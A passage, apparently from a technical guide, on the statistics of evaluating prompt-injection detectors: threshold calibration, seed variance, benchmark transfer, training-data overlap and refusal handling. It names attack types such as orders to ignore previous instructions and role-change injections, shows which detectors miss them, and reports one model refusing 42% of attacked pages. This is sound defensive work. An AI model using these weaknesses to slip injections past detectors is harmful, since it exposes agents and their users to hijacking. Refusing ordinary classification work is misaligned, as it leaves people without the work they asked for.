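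With only three groups, no formula is reliable. A bootstrap draws the same template all three times in an average of one resample out of nine, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also gave poor intervals on small samples. They suggest Bayesian models that estimate the spread between groups. A simpler option is to report recall for each template, so readers can see whether one detector leads on all of them or its overall lead comes from just one.

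The right unit to resample depends on the claim. For a claim about these three templates in new tool outputs, the evaluator should group attacks by tool call, since each call appears once with every template. Benign inputs should also be grouped if several come from the same document, user or task. Liu resampled whole tasks for the share of tasks blocked, but single outputs for recall at 1% FPR.

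### How many benign inputs a threshold needs

The earlier procedure for choosing a threshold controls the FPR only on average over possible calibration sets. With 585 independent benign inputs and five false alarms allowed, the true FPR will exceed 1% about 47% of the time, and 95% of the time it will fall between 0.4% and 2.0%.

An operator who has promised to keep the FPR below a limit needs a stronger guarantee. Neyman-Pearson classification is the branch of statistics that limits one kind of error and minimizes the other within that limit. In a 2018 paper, Tong, Feng and Li showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the chance of the FPR exceeding the limit small, for any distribution of scores.

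The strictest useful threshold lies just above the highest score in the calibration set. Let t be the score that a share F of all benign inputs reach or exceed, where F is the limit. The threshold is too low only if every calibration input scored below t. Each has a probability of 1 − F of doing so, and for n independent inputs the probability is (1 − F)^n. For 95% confidence this must be at most 5%:

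n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The operator needs at least 299 benign inputs for a limit of 1% and at least 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. With fewer, even a threshold above every calibration score lacks the guarantee.

A threshold set above every benign score depends on a single input, the highest-scoring benign one, and can greatly reduce recall. With a larger calibration set, the operator can set the threshold lower and accept a few false alarms in that set.

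| False alarms allowed in the calibration set | Benign inputs for a 1% limit | Benign inputs for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,500 |

With 585 independent inputs, an operator who wants this guarantee at a 1% FPR can allow one false alarm in the calibration set, while the rule that controls only the average allows five. With 195 inputs, the lowest FPR the operator can guarantee is about 1.5%. The guarantee also assumes that future benign inputs come from the same source as the calibration set.

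### Training the same detector again

The uncertainty so far concerns one finished detector. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, so training again on the same data with a different seed produces a different detector. A paper that claims a new design or training method is better has to show a gain larger than the variation between runs.

Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes for Gemini with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest error on separate validation data. This lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 points compared with the median seed. The best probe design had an error 3.9 points lower than the mean-pooled linear probe when both used their median seeds.

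To compare designs, they asked how often one would beat another if someone repeated the process of training 100 probes and keeping the best. They estimated this by resampling from the seeds they had. Their selected rolling attention probe beat the plain attention probe in more than 99.6% of draws. It beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51% of draws and a version of itself that takes single-token maxima at test time in 48%. The published test errors of 2.64%, 2.53% and 2.50% therefore don't establish how these three designs rank. The team preferred the rolling attention probe, even though its error was the highest, because the error of the version with maxima varied much more.

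Those percentages account for random variation in training but not in which prompts ended up in the test set. In the same study, the error bars for probes reflect the choice of seeds, while those for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash reflect the finite test set. Because the bars reflect different sources of uncertainty, comparing their lengths doesn't show which classifier's error is known more precisely.

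Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa-v3 five times and tuned a threshold for each run. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, but F1 on the main test set of PIDS-Bench had a standard deviation of less than 0.1 points. Their conclusion that unstable thresholds didn't lead to unstable performance holds for F1, but the FPR on hard benign inputs from public collections varied more, averaging 32.8% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A developer who trained the model once could have reported an FPR several points higher or lower with almost the same F1.

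The same study shows that an interval can look precise because it leaves out the variation between training runs. Shire and Kim added 419 hard benign examples to the training data, and DistilBERT's FPR on those inputs fell from 46.1% to 39.0%. A bootstrap over the test prompts gave an interval of 5.8 to 8.4 points for the reduction. But a t-test across the five pairs of training runs gave a p-value of 0.13, which corresponds to an interval from a reduction of about 17 points to an increase of about 3.

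The first interval applies to the ten models Shire and Kim had already trained, and the second to what another developer could expect from the same change. They rely on the second and call the improvement suggestive. They also apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences. With five pairs, its p-value can't fall below 0.0625 even if all five runs improve, so at least six pairs are needed to reach the usual 5% level.

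### Choosing the best of many

The top detector in a large comparison is probably good, but probably also lucky. Suppose fifteen detectors all have a true recall of 70%, and an evaluator tests them on 432 attacks. Each measured recall has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the sampling errors are independent, the highest measured recall will be about 73.8% on average, although no detector is better than any other. When the detectors are tested on the same attacks, their sampling errors are partly correlated, which makes this overestimate smaller.

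Choosing the detector with the highest measured recall also favours measurements with large errors. A detector whose threshold depends on two or three unusual benign inputs is more likely to have a measured recall far above or far below its true recall than one with a stable threshold.

Automated searches can make thousands of such comparisons. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to generate and test about 2,500 probe designs. They believe a large early improvement came partly from "climbing randomness", because some random seeds happened to score well on the metric. The designs improved on the original attention probe by less on the test data than they had during the search. They reduced the noise by training each design with several seeds.

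Researchers can avoid this problem by making their choices on one set of data and reporting results on another. The Gemini study chose seeds this way, and the best seed on the test set was often much better than the one chosen on the validation set. Reporting the best test seed would have overstated the design's performance, because its advantage came from luck that no developer could reproduce. A paper that tests several detectors, prompts or thresholds should also report how many it tried.

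### Reading a difference without error bars

Many papers report results only as percentages. A reader can still judge whether a difference could be chance if the paper gives the number of attacks. The next table shows the smallest gap between two recalls for which the 95% confidence interval of the gap excludes zero, assuming the two results are independent.

| Attacks in the test | Recalls near 50% | Recalls near 90% |
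|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 8.3 points |
| 400 | 6.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

If both detectors are tested on the same attacks, a smaller gap may be statistically significant, but a lead of five or fewer attacks can't reach the 5% level, however many attacks the test contains. In the most favourable case, one detector catches everything the other catches plus d more attacks. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5^d, which is 6.25% for five attacks and 3.1% for six.

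Converting percentages back into counts therefore helps. The selected Gemini probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and the AlphaEvolve design missed 4.76%, which would be 7 and 11 attacks in a test set of 231. On hard benign conversations, their FPRs were 11.48% and 6.56%. All the published rates for those conversations are multiples of 1/61, so these are probably 7 and 4 false alarms out of 61. Neither difference could be statistically significant under McNemar's test.

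For recall at a low FPR, it also helps to multiply the FPR by the number of benign inputs, which gives the number of false positives allowed. If that is only about five, a few texts determine the threshold, and the gaps between detectors in the table are too small to rule out chance. Recall at nearby FPRs shows how serious the problem is. The figure at 1% FPR is trustworthy if recall barely changes between 0.5% and 2%, but not if it doubles over that range.

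A second result adds evidence only to the extent that it uses new data. On Liu's set with five other templates, Wolf Defender again scored higher than Prompt Guard 2, 83.9% to 78.8%. The attack wordings were mostly new, so luck with the first three templates is a less likely explanation. But both comparisons apparently used the same benign outputs to set the thresholds, so an error in either threshold would have affected both results.

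An operator choosing between them now can reasonably prefer Wolf Defender if the two cost the same, since the best estimate is that it performs better. Paying more for it, or replacing a working Prompt Guard 2, would need better evidence. Liu has released the detectors' scores, so anyone can count the disagreements and run the paired bootstrap on distinct benign outputs.

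## Whether a result on one test set holds on another

The ranking of Wolf Defender and the larger Prompt Guard 2 depends on the kind of text they are tested on. Wolf Defender keeps its lead over Prompt Guard 2 when Liu changes the attack templates, but loses it on BIPIA, a benchmark that hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. On BIPIA, Wolf Defender catches 3.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), and Prompt Guard 2 catches 10.4%. The BIPIA test has 2,435 attacks, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference.

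### Chance error and the choice of data

A detector's test result can differ from its performance in deployment because the test sample was unusual by chance, or because the test inputs are of a different kind from the real ones. Adding more test inputs of the same kind reduces only the first error.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance error, so even a narrow one applies only to the population that the evaluator sampled. Liu reports that PIGuard has a recall of 95.1% on BIPIA at 1% FPR (confidence interval 93.1% to 96.1%), but only 2.1% on AgentDojo (0.0% to 4.4%). Both intervals may be correct for their own benchmark, but neither could be used to predict recall on the other.

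If a detector's true recall varies from one kind of data to another with a standard deviation of B, a test with N attacks spread evenly over K kinds has roughly this error:

variance of average recall ≈ B² / K + R(1 − R) / N

Suppose recall averages 80% and B is 15 percentage points. The standard error is 15.1 points with 400 attacks of one kind, and still 15.0 with 40,000. Spreading the 400 attacks over ten kinds would reduce it to 5.1. The formula assumes that the kinds are a random sample of those the detector will encounter. The kinds in public benchmarks are not, so the real error can be larger.

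ROC-AUC also changes with the kind of data. For ProtectAI v2, Shire and Kim report 0.974 on the main test set of PIDS-Bench, while Liu reports 0.82 on AgentDojo and 0.32 on BIPIA, which is worse than chance.

### How far rankings transfer

Even if recall rises and falls between benchmarks, a benchmark could still help with choosing a detector if it put the candidates in the right order. Liu measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of detectors:

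τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. The table gives pair counts for recall at 1% FPR, based on Liu's published figures. Liu reports the last three values of tau, and the first follows from his results for the two sets of AgentDojo templates.

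| Test sets compared | Same order | Opposite orders | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo with three templates, AgentDojo with five others | 97 | 8 | 0.85 |
| BIPIA, τ-bench | 69 | 36 | 0.31 |
| AgentDojo, τ-bench | 67 | 38 | 0.28 |
| BIPIA, AgentDojo | 53 | 52 | 0.01 |

The ranking of detectors barely changes when the attacks are reworded but the simulated tools stay the same, though this may be partly because both AgentDojo sets seem to share the same benign outputs. The ranking changes much more when the tools are different. Picking whichever of two detectors scores higher on BIPIA is about as likely to give the better one on AgentDojo as picking at random.

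With only fifteen detectors, tau is uncertain. If two rankings were unrelated, tau would typically differ from zero by about 0.19 by chance. The values of 0.28 and 0.31 are therefore compatible with either no relation between the rankings or a moderate one.

Individual detectors show how large the changes can be.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
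| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

The kinds of attack in a test set explain some of these changes. Within BIPIA, Sheltron catches 87% of the attacks that alter how the model answers the user's own question, and the Qwen judge catches 1%. On attacks that plant harmful code, Sheltron catches 16% and the judge 61%. An evaluator could make either one score higher than the other by changing the proportions of these two kinds of attack. For attacks that ask for an unrelated, harmless task, PIGuard catches 93%, Prompt Guard 1 catches 39%, and none of the others catches more than 20%.

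Detectors' ranking by false positive rate (FPR) carries over between test sets better than their ranking by recall. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, the rank correlation (tau) for FPR at default thresholds is 0.67. This isn't quite comparable to the figure for recall, because a detector with a very high default threshold will raise few false alarms on any test set. The rates themselves also change, even where the order holds. Prismor's FPR rises from 6.5% on AgentDojo to 46.2% on τ-bench, and ProtectAI v2's rises from 30.1% to 66.9%.

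Results on ordinary prose don't predict either level. ProtectAI v2 flags only 0.5% of educational web pages and 1.2% of business emails. An operator who plans to screen tool outputs therefore has to measure the false positive rate on tool outputs, which requires only harmless examples.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's developers have published its training data, so Liu searched it for text from the benchmarks. He found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including full emails, tables and programming answers. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Of the 75 text attacks in the training half, 65 appeared in PIGuard's data. None of the test-half attacks did, and the 95.1% recall was measured only on those.

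Training on one half of a dataset and testing on the other is ordinary practice, and PIGuard hadn't memorized the attacks it was tested on. But the attacks in both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of document. Including the training-half attacks in the test would raise PIGuard's recall only from 95.1% to 97.9%. The score therefore measures how well PIGuard handles data like its training data. In a 2025 comparison that Liu cites, Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively.

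Another comparison suggests that the surrounding text matters more than the attack's wording. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents that use tools, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in product names on τ-bench. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the other nine attacks. Nine attacks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from training on the wording.

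Horizon-Labs' detector scores highest on both agent benchmarks, apparently because it was trained on structured tool outputs with instructions planted in them. Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its training data. Liu searched the five training sources that contain injections in documents or tool outputs and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks.

Training on similar inputs doesn't guarantee success, however. Sheltron's documentation also describes training on agent data, yet it catches only 20.1% of attacks on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2 has no reported training of this kind, yet it catches more than half on both agent benchmarks. The other thirteen detectors have too little published information for a search, so the explanation rests mainly on two cases. The search also finds only exact copies, so it would miss paraphrases.

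Liu's study is a single preprint that used simulated tools. He chose where to place the attacks in τ-bench himself, and other detectors might do better on attacks placed in product reviews or messages from sellers. The large differences between benchmarks are better established than the exact ranking of detectors on any one of them.

### Leaving one dataset out

A developer can test for this problem before release by keeping a whole source of data out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, applies this test to probes that read a language model's activations. Its benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include jailbreaks and harmful requests as well as prompt injections.

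An ordinary evaluation divides every dataset between training and testing, so the probe has seen examples from each source. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation works as follows.

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the probe on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has served as the test.

Fomin merged two of the datasets for this purpose because both came from password-extraction games and used identical system prompts. If they had stayed separate, holding out either one would have left a very similar dataset in the training data.

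Overall ROC-AUC was 8.4 percentage points higher with ordinary splits than with whole datasets held out. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1% to 25%, so the probe did much worse on some of them than the average shows.

This is partly because six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign inputs. A probe can label an input from one of these datasets correctly just by recognizing the dataset's style or subject. In an ordinary split, this shortcut also works on the test data. Fomin found that 28% of the features that contributed most to the classification were shortcuts of this kind, whose link to the label depended on which datasets were included.

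Single-source datasets also limit which metrics an evaluator can report. If a dataset contains only attacks or only benign inputs, an evaluator can't calculate ROC-AUC, which needs both. Accuracy equals recall on an attack-only dataset and one minus the FPR on a benign-only dataset. A 25-point fall in accuracy would therefore mean more missed attacks on the first and more false alarms on the second, which need different remedies.

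Leaving datasets out tests a training method, because each round trains a new probe. It doesn't test a finished detector already trained on most of the public data. It also measures only transfer between public datasets. The security company HiddenLayer, in a guide to these datasets, warns that many contain weak or outdated attacks, or entries from hacking contests with one narrow goal, such as making a model print "I have been PWNED". HiddenLayer sells detectors, so it has an interest in making this point, but a detector that transfers among such datasets could still fail on real traffic.

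### Hard benign inputs in PIDS-Bench

PIDS-Bench changes the test data in a more controlled way. Shire and Kim started with a main corpus of 35,000 prompts and kept all paraphrases of a prompt in the same split, so that no test prompt was a paraphrase of a training prompt. They then built five more sets: hard benign inputs, attacks disguised by altered characters, prompts from four specialist fields, prompts in unfamiliar formats, and a set with a more even mix of attack types.

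The hard benign set has 1,472 prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 from three public collections, keeping those about subjects such as security or system prompts. They wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible without containing one.

At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa-v3 had an F1 of 0.988 on the main test set and flagged 1.2% of its benign prompts. It flagged 31.4% of the hard prompts from public collections and 48.1% of those written for the benchmark. The earlier finding that no threshold combined an F1 of at least 0.95 with an FPR of 10% or less on the public hard prompts held in every training run. With F1 kept at 0.95 or above, DeBERTa-v3's lowest FPR on those prompts ranged from 15.0% to 31.1% across runs.

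The result depends on the required F1. With a threshold chosen on the hard prompts themselves, DistilBERT could keep its FPR on the whole hard set to 10% or less, with a recall of 78.9%. An operator who could accept more missed attacks would have had a usable threshold, at least on these data.

Shire and Kim added 419 hard benign examples to the training data, and again the improvement was mostly on prompts similar to the training examples. DeBERTa-v3's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the benchmark, which the added examples resembled, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. A developer who tested only on the written prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

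The source of the prompts also changes which detector looks better. ProtectAI's model flagged 8.3% of the public hard prompts and 41.0% of the written ones, while Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, flagged 23.7% and 9.7%. Changing a detector's threshold moves both of its rates in the same direction, so the opposite patterns can't be due to thresholds alone.

DistilBERT failed in different ways in two specialist fields, and a single score would combine these failures. On prompts about code, its recall fell to 43.5%, with an FPR of 2.9%. On legal text, its recall was 99.2%, but its FPR was 25.4%.

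### What a stress set says about service

Shire and Kim caution that the rates on hard benign prompts don't predict the FPR in service, because they chose the prompts to provoke false alarms. To estimate that FPR, an operator has to weight the rates on hard and ordinary prompts by each type's share of benign traffic, as with the length bins. The results below use DeBERTa-v3's rates on the public hard prompts and the main test set.

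| Share of benign traffic that is hard | FPR in service |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 16.3% |

The stress set may hardly change the estimate for a general chat service, but it could matter more than the main test set for a company that answers questions about software security. Even the rate on ordinary benign prompts is uncertain, because a language model paraphrased all of those taken from public collections, and real users write differently.

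A stress set is more useful for finding a weakness than for estimating how often it occurs. The 31.4% figure shows that DeBERTa-v3 often mistakes talk about attacks for attacks. Estimating how many users would notice requires a sample of the operator's own traffic.

### The same attack in different page views

When two benchmarks give different results, they usually differ in their attacks, subjects, formats and lengths all at once. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) held the attack and the page constant and changed only the form in which a detector reads the page. Its benchmark, published in October 2026, has 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair is a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector cannot tell them apart by subject or source.

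Most of the injections come from real websites that an AI browsing agent had visited. Every page is available as HTML, Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree (the page outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot. Chen and colleagues ran sixteen existing models on the three text views of 18,350 test pages. They also ran a small detector that they had trained on other pairs from the benchmark.

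The rankings of detectors by F1 on HTML and on Markdown have a Kendall's tau of 0.79, with 122 of the 136 pairs in the same order on both. Most of this agreement comes from pairs of detectors that differ widely in performance. Twelve of the fourteen reversals involve six detectors whose F1 scores on HTML lie within 2.2 points of each other.

| Model | F1 on HTML | F1 on Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (answered pages only) | 0.904 | 0.886 |
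| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 | 0.890 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.892 | 0.870 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.890 | 0.893 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889 | 0.901 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882 | 0.895 |

The six models form fifteen pairs, and the change of view reversed twelve of them. Chance explains some of the closest cases, but it can't explain all twelve, because with 18,350 pages the standard error of each model's accuracy is only about 0.25 points.

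The change of view also affects some attacks more than others. On Markdown, recall was 4.2 points lower for explicit orders to ignore previous instructions and 13.7 to 15.9 points lower for three subtler kinds of attack, such as text that tries to change the agent's preferences, even though every view contained the full injection. A developer should therefore test a detector on the view that the agent will use.

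The published rankings combine all languages and mainly measure performance on English. The test pages include injections in dozens of languages, but 8,350 of the 9,175 injections contain English, while 314 contain Spanish, 92 German and 17 Japanese. Ranking detectors reliably in the less common languages would require many more attacks. With 92 German attacks, a measured recall of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval extending about eight points to either side.

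The attacks in the benchmark are real, but they aren't a random sample of what attackers send. An existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases first picked out candidate pages. Three language models then voted twice on each page, and a page stayed in if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. Attacks that all these filters missed can't appear in the test. GPT-5.5 was one of the voters and is also one of the models tested, so the benchmark may favour it.

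The team's own detector has the highest F1 in all three views, including 0.983 on HTML. Like PIGuard on BIPIA, it was trained on data from the benchmark it was tested on, so its lead over models that weren't may not hold on other pages.

The attacks also changed during collection. The share that tried to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. Because each real injection has a date, an evaluator can train a detector on those seen before a given date and test it on later ones. Attackers who adapt to a particular detector lower its recall further, so recall on fixed attacks is an upper bound on recall against these attackers.

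### Labels and missing answers

Two evaluators can also get different results from the same inputs because they label or count them differently. For example, Liu's first labelling method, the text search, missed all 144 copies of one multi-line attack and would have added them to the 585 benign outputs.

A perfect detector would have flagged all 144 mislabelled attacks, for an apparent FPR of 19.8%. Its recall at 1% FPR would have suffered even more, because that limit allows only seven false alarms among the 729 outputs labelled benign. The threshold would have had to rise until only seven of the mislabelled attacks scored above it. If the detector scored mislabelled and correctly labelled attacks alike, its measured recall would have fallen to about 5%. A detector that missed the mislabelled attacks would have lost much less recall.

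Even a few wrong labels matter at a low FPR. When Shire and Kim checked 200 of their hard benign prompts, the first annotator judged that three (1.5%) were not clearly benign. That share hardly affects an FPR of 31%, but in a test of recall at 1% FPR, if 1.5% of the prompts labeled benign were actually attacks, they could account for all the false positives allowed.

Missing answers raise a similar problem. Chen and colleagues normally left out pages on which a model refused to answer or returned a malformed result. These were a small share of pages for most models, but Claude Fable 5.1 refused 42.0% of the attacked HTML pages and 18.2% of the clean ones. The team therefore published its results both with refusals left out and with refusals counted as flags.

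| Treatment of refusals | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90.1% | 6.5% | 0.904 |
| Left out, with the two classes weighted equally | 90.1% | 6.5% | 0.917 |
| Counted as flags | 94.3% | 23.6% | 0.866 |
| Counted as benign verdicts | 52.3% | 5.3% | 0.663 |

The model ranks third of seventeen on HTML if refusals are left out and eighth if they are counted as flags. The second row differs from the first because the model refused attacked pages more often than benign ones, so attacks make up only 41.5% of the pages it answered. F1 depends on that share. If attacked and benign pages were weighted equally, the model's F1 would be slightly above the 0.916 of GPT-6 Astra, the best of the existing models.

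Refusals should be scored according to how the deployed system handles them. If the system blocks a page whenever the detector fails to answer, a refusal counts as a flag. If it lets the page through, a refusal on an attack counts as a miss. Excluding refusals leaves out pages that the system would still have to block or let through.

Exclusions can also change the kind of input tested. Jev 1.13 returned results for only 88.4% of the HTML pages because the others exceeded its length limit, so its HTML score is based on shorter pages than the other detectors' scores are.

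### Checking a gap of one or two points

When one detector beats another by one or two points, a reader can check the result in the following order, starting with the information that should be in the paper.

1. Check that both figures use the same inputs, metric and FPR, and the same rules for labels and missing answers. If they don't, the gap can't be interpreted.
2. Convert the gap into a number of inputs and compare it with chance error, including the error in the threshold.
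3. Find out whether either detector trained on the benchmark or on data made in the same way, and whether either helped to select or label the inputs.
4. Look for the same order on a second test set from a different source, and in each breakdown by attack type, format and length.
5. Run both detectors on harmless inputs from the intended service, with thresholds chosen in advance, and compare their false alarms.
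6. If the order still matters, test recall on attacks placed in the service's own kind of text.

For example, GPT-5.5 leads Claude Sonnet 5 by 1.1 points of F1 and 1.5 points of accuracy on the HTML pages of BrowseSafe++. Both models read the same pages with the same prompt, and unlike Fable 5.1, neither had enough missing answers to distort the comparison. The accuracy gap is about 280 pages, more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, GPT-5.5 helped select the attacks, which is a reason for caution.

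On the fourth check, Claude Sonnet 5 leads on Markdown by 0.6 points of F1 and GPT-5.5 leads on the accessibility tree by 2.2 points, so neither is better in general. Each model also flags between 19% and 28% of the clean pages, depending on the view. These false positive rates are far larger than the gaps in F1, and an operator who planned to block flagged pages would have to reject both models.
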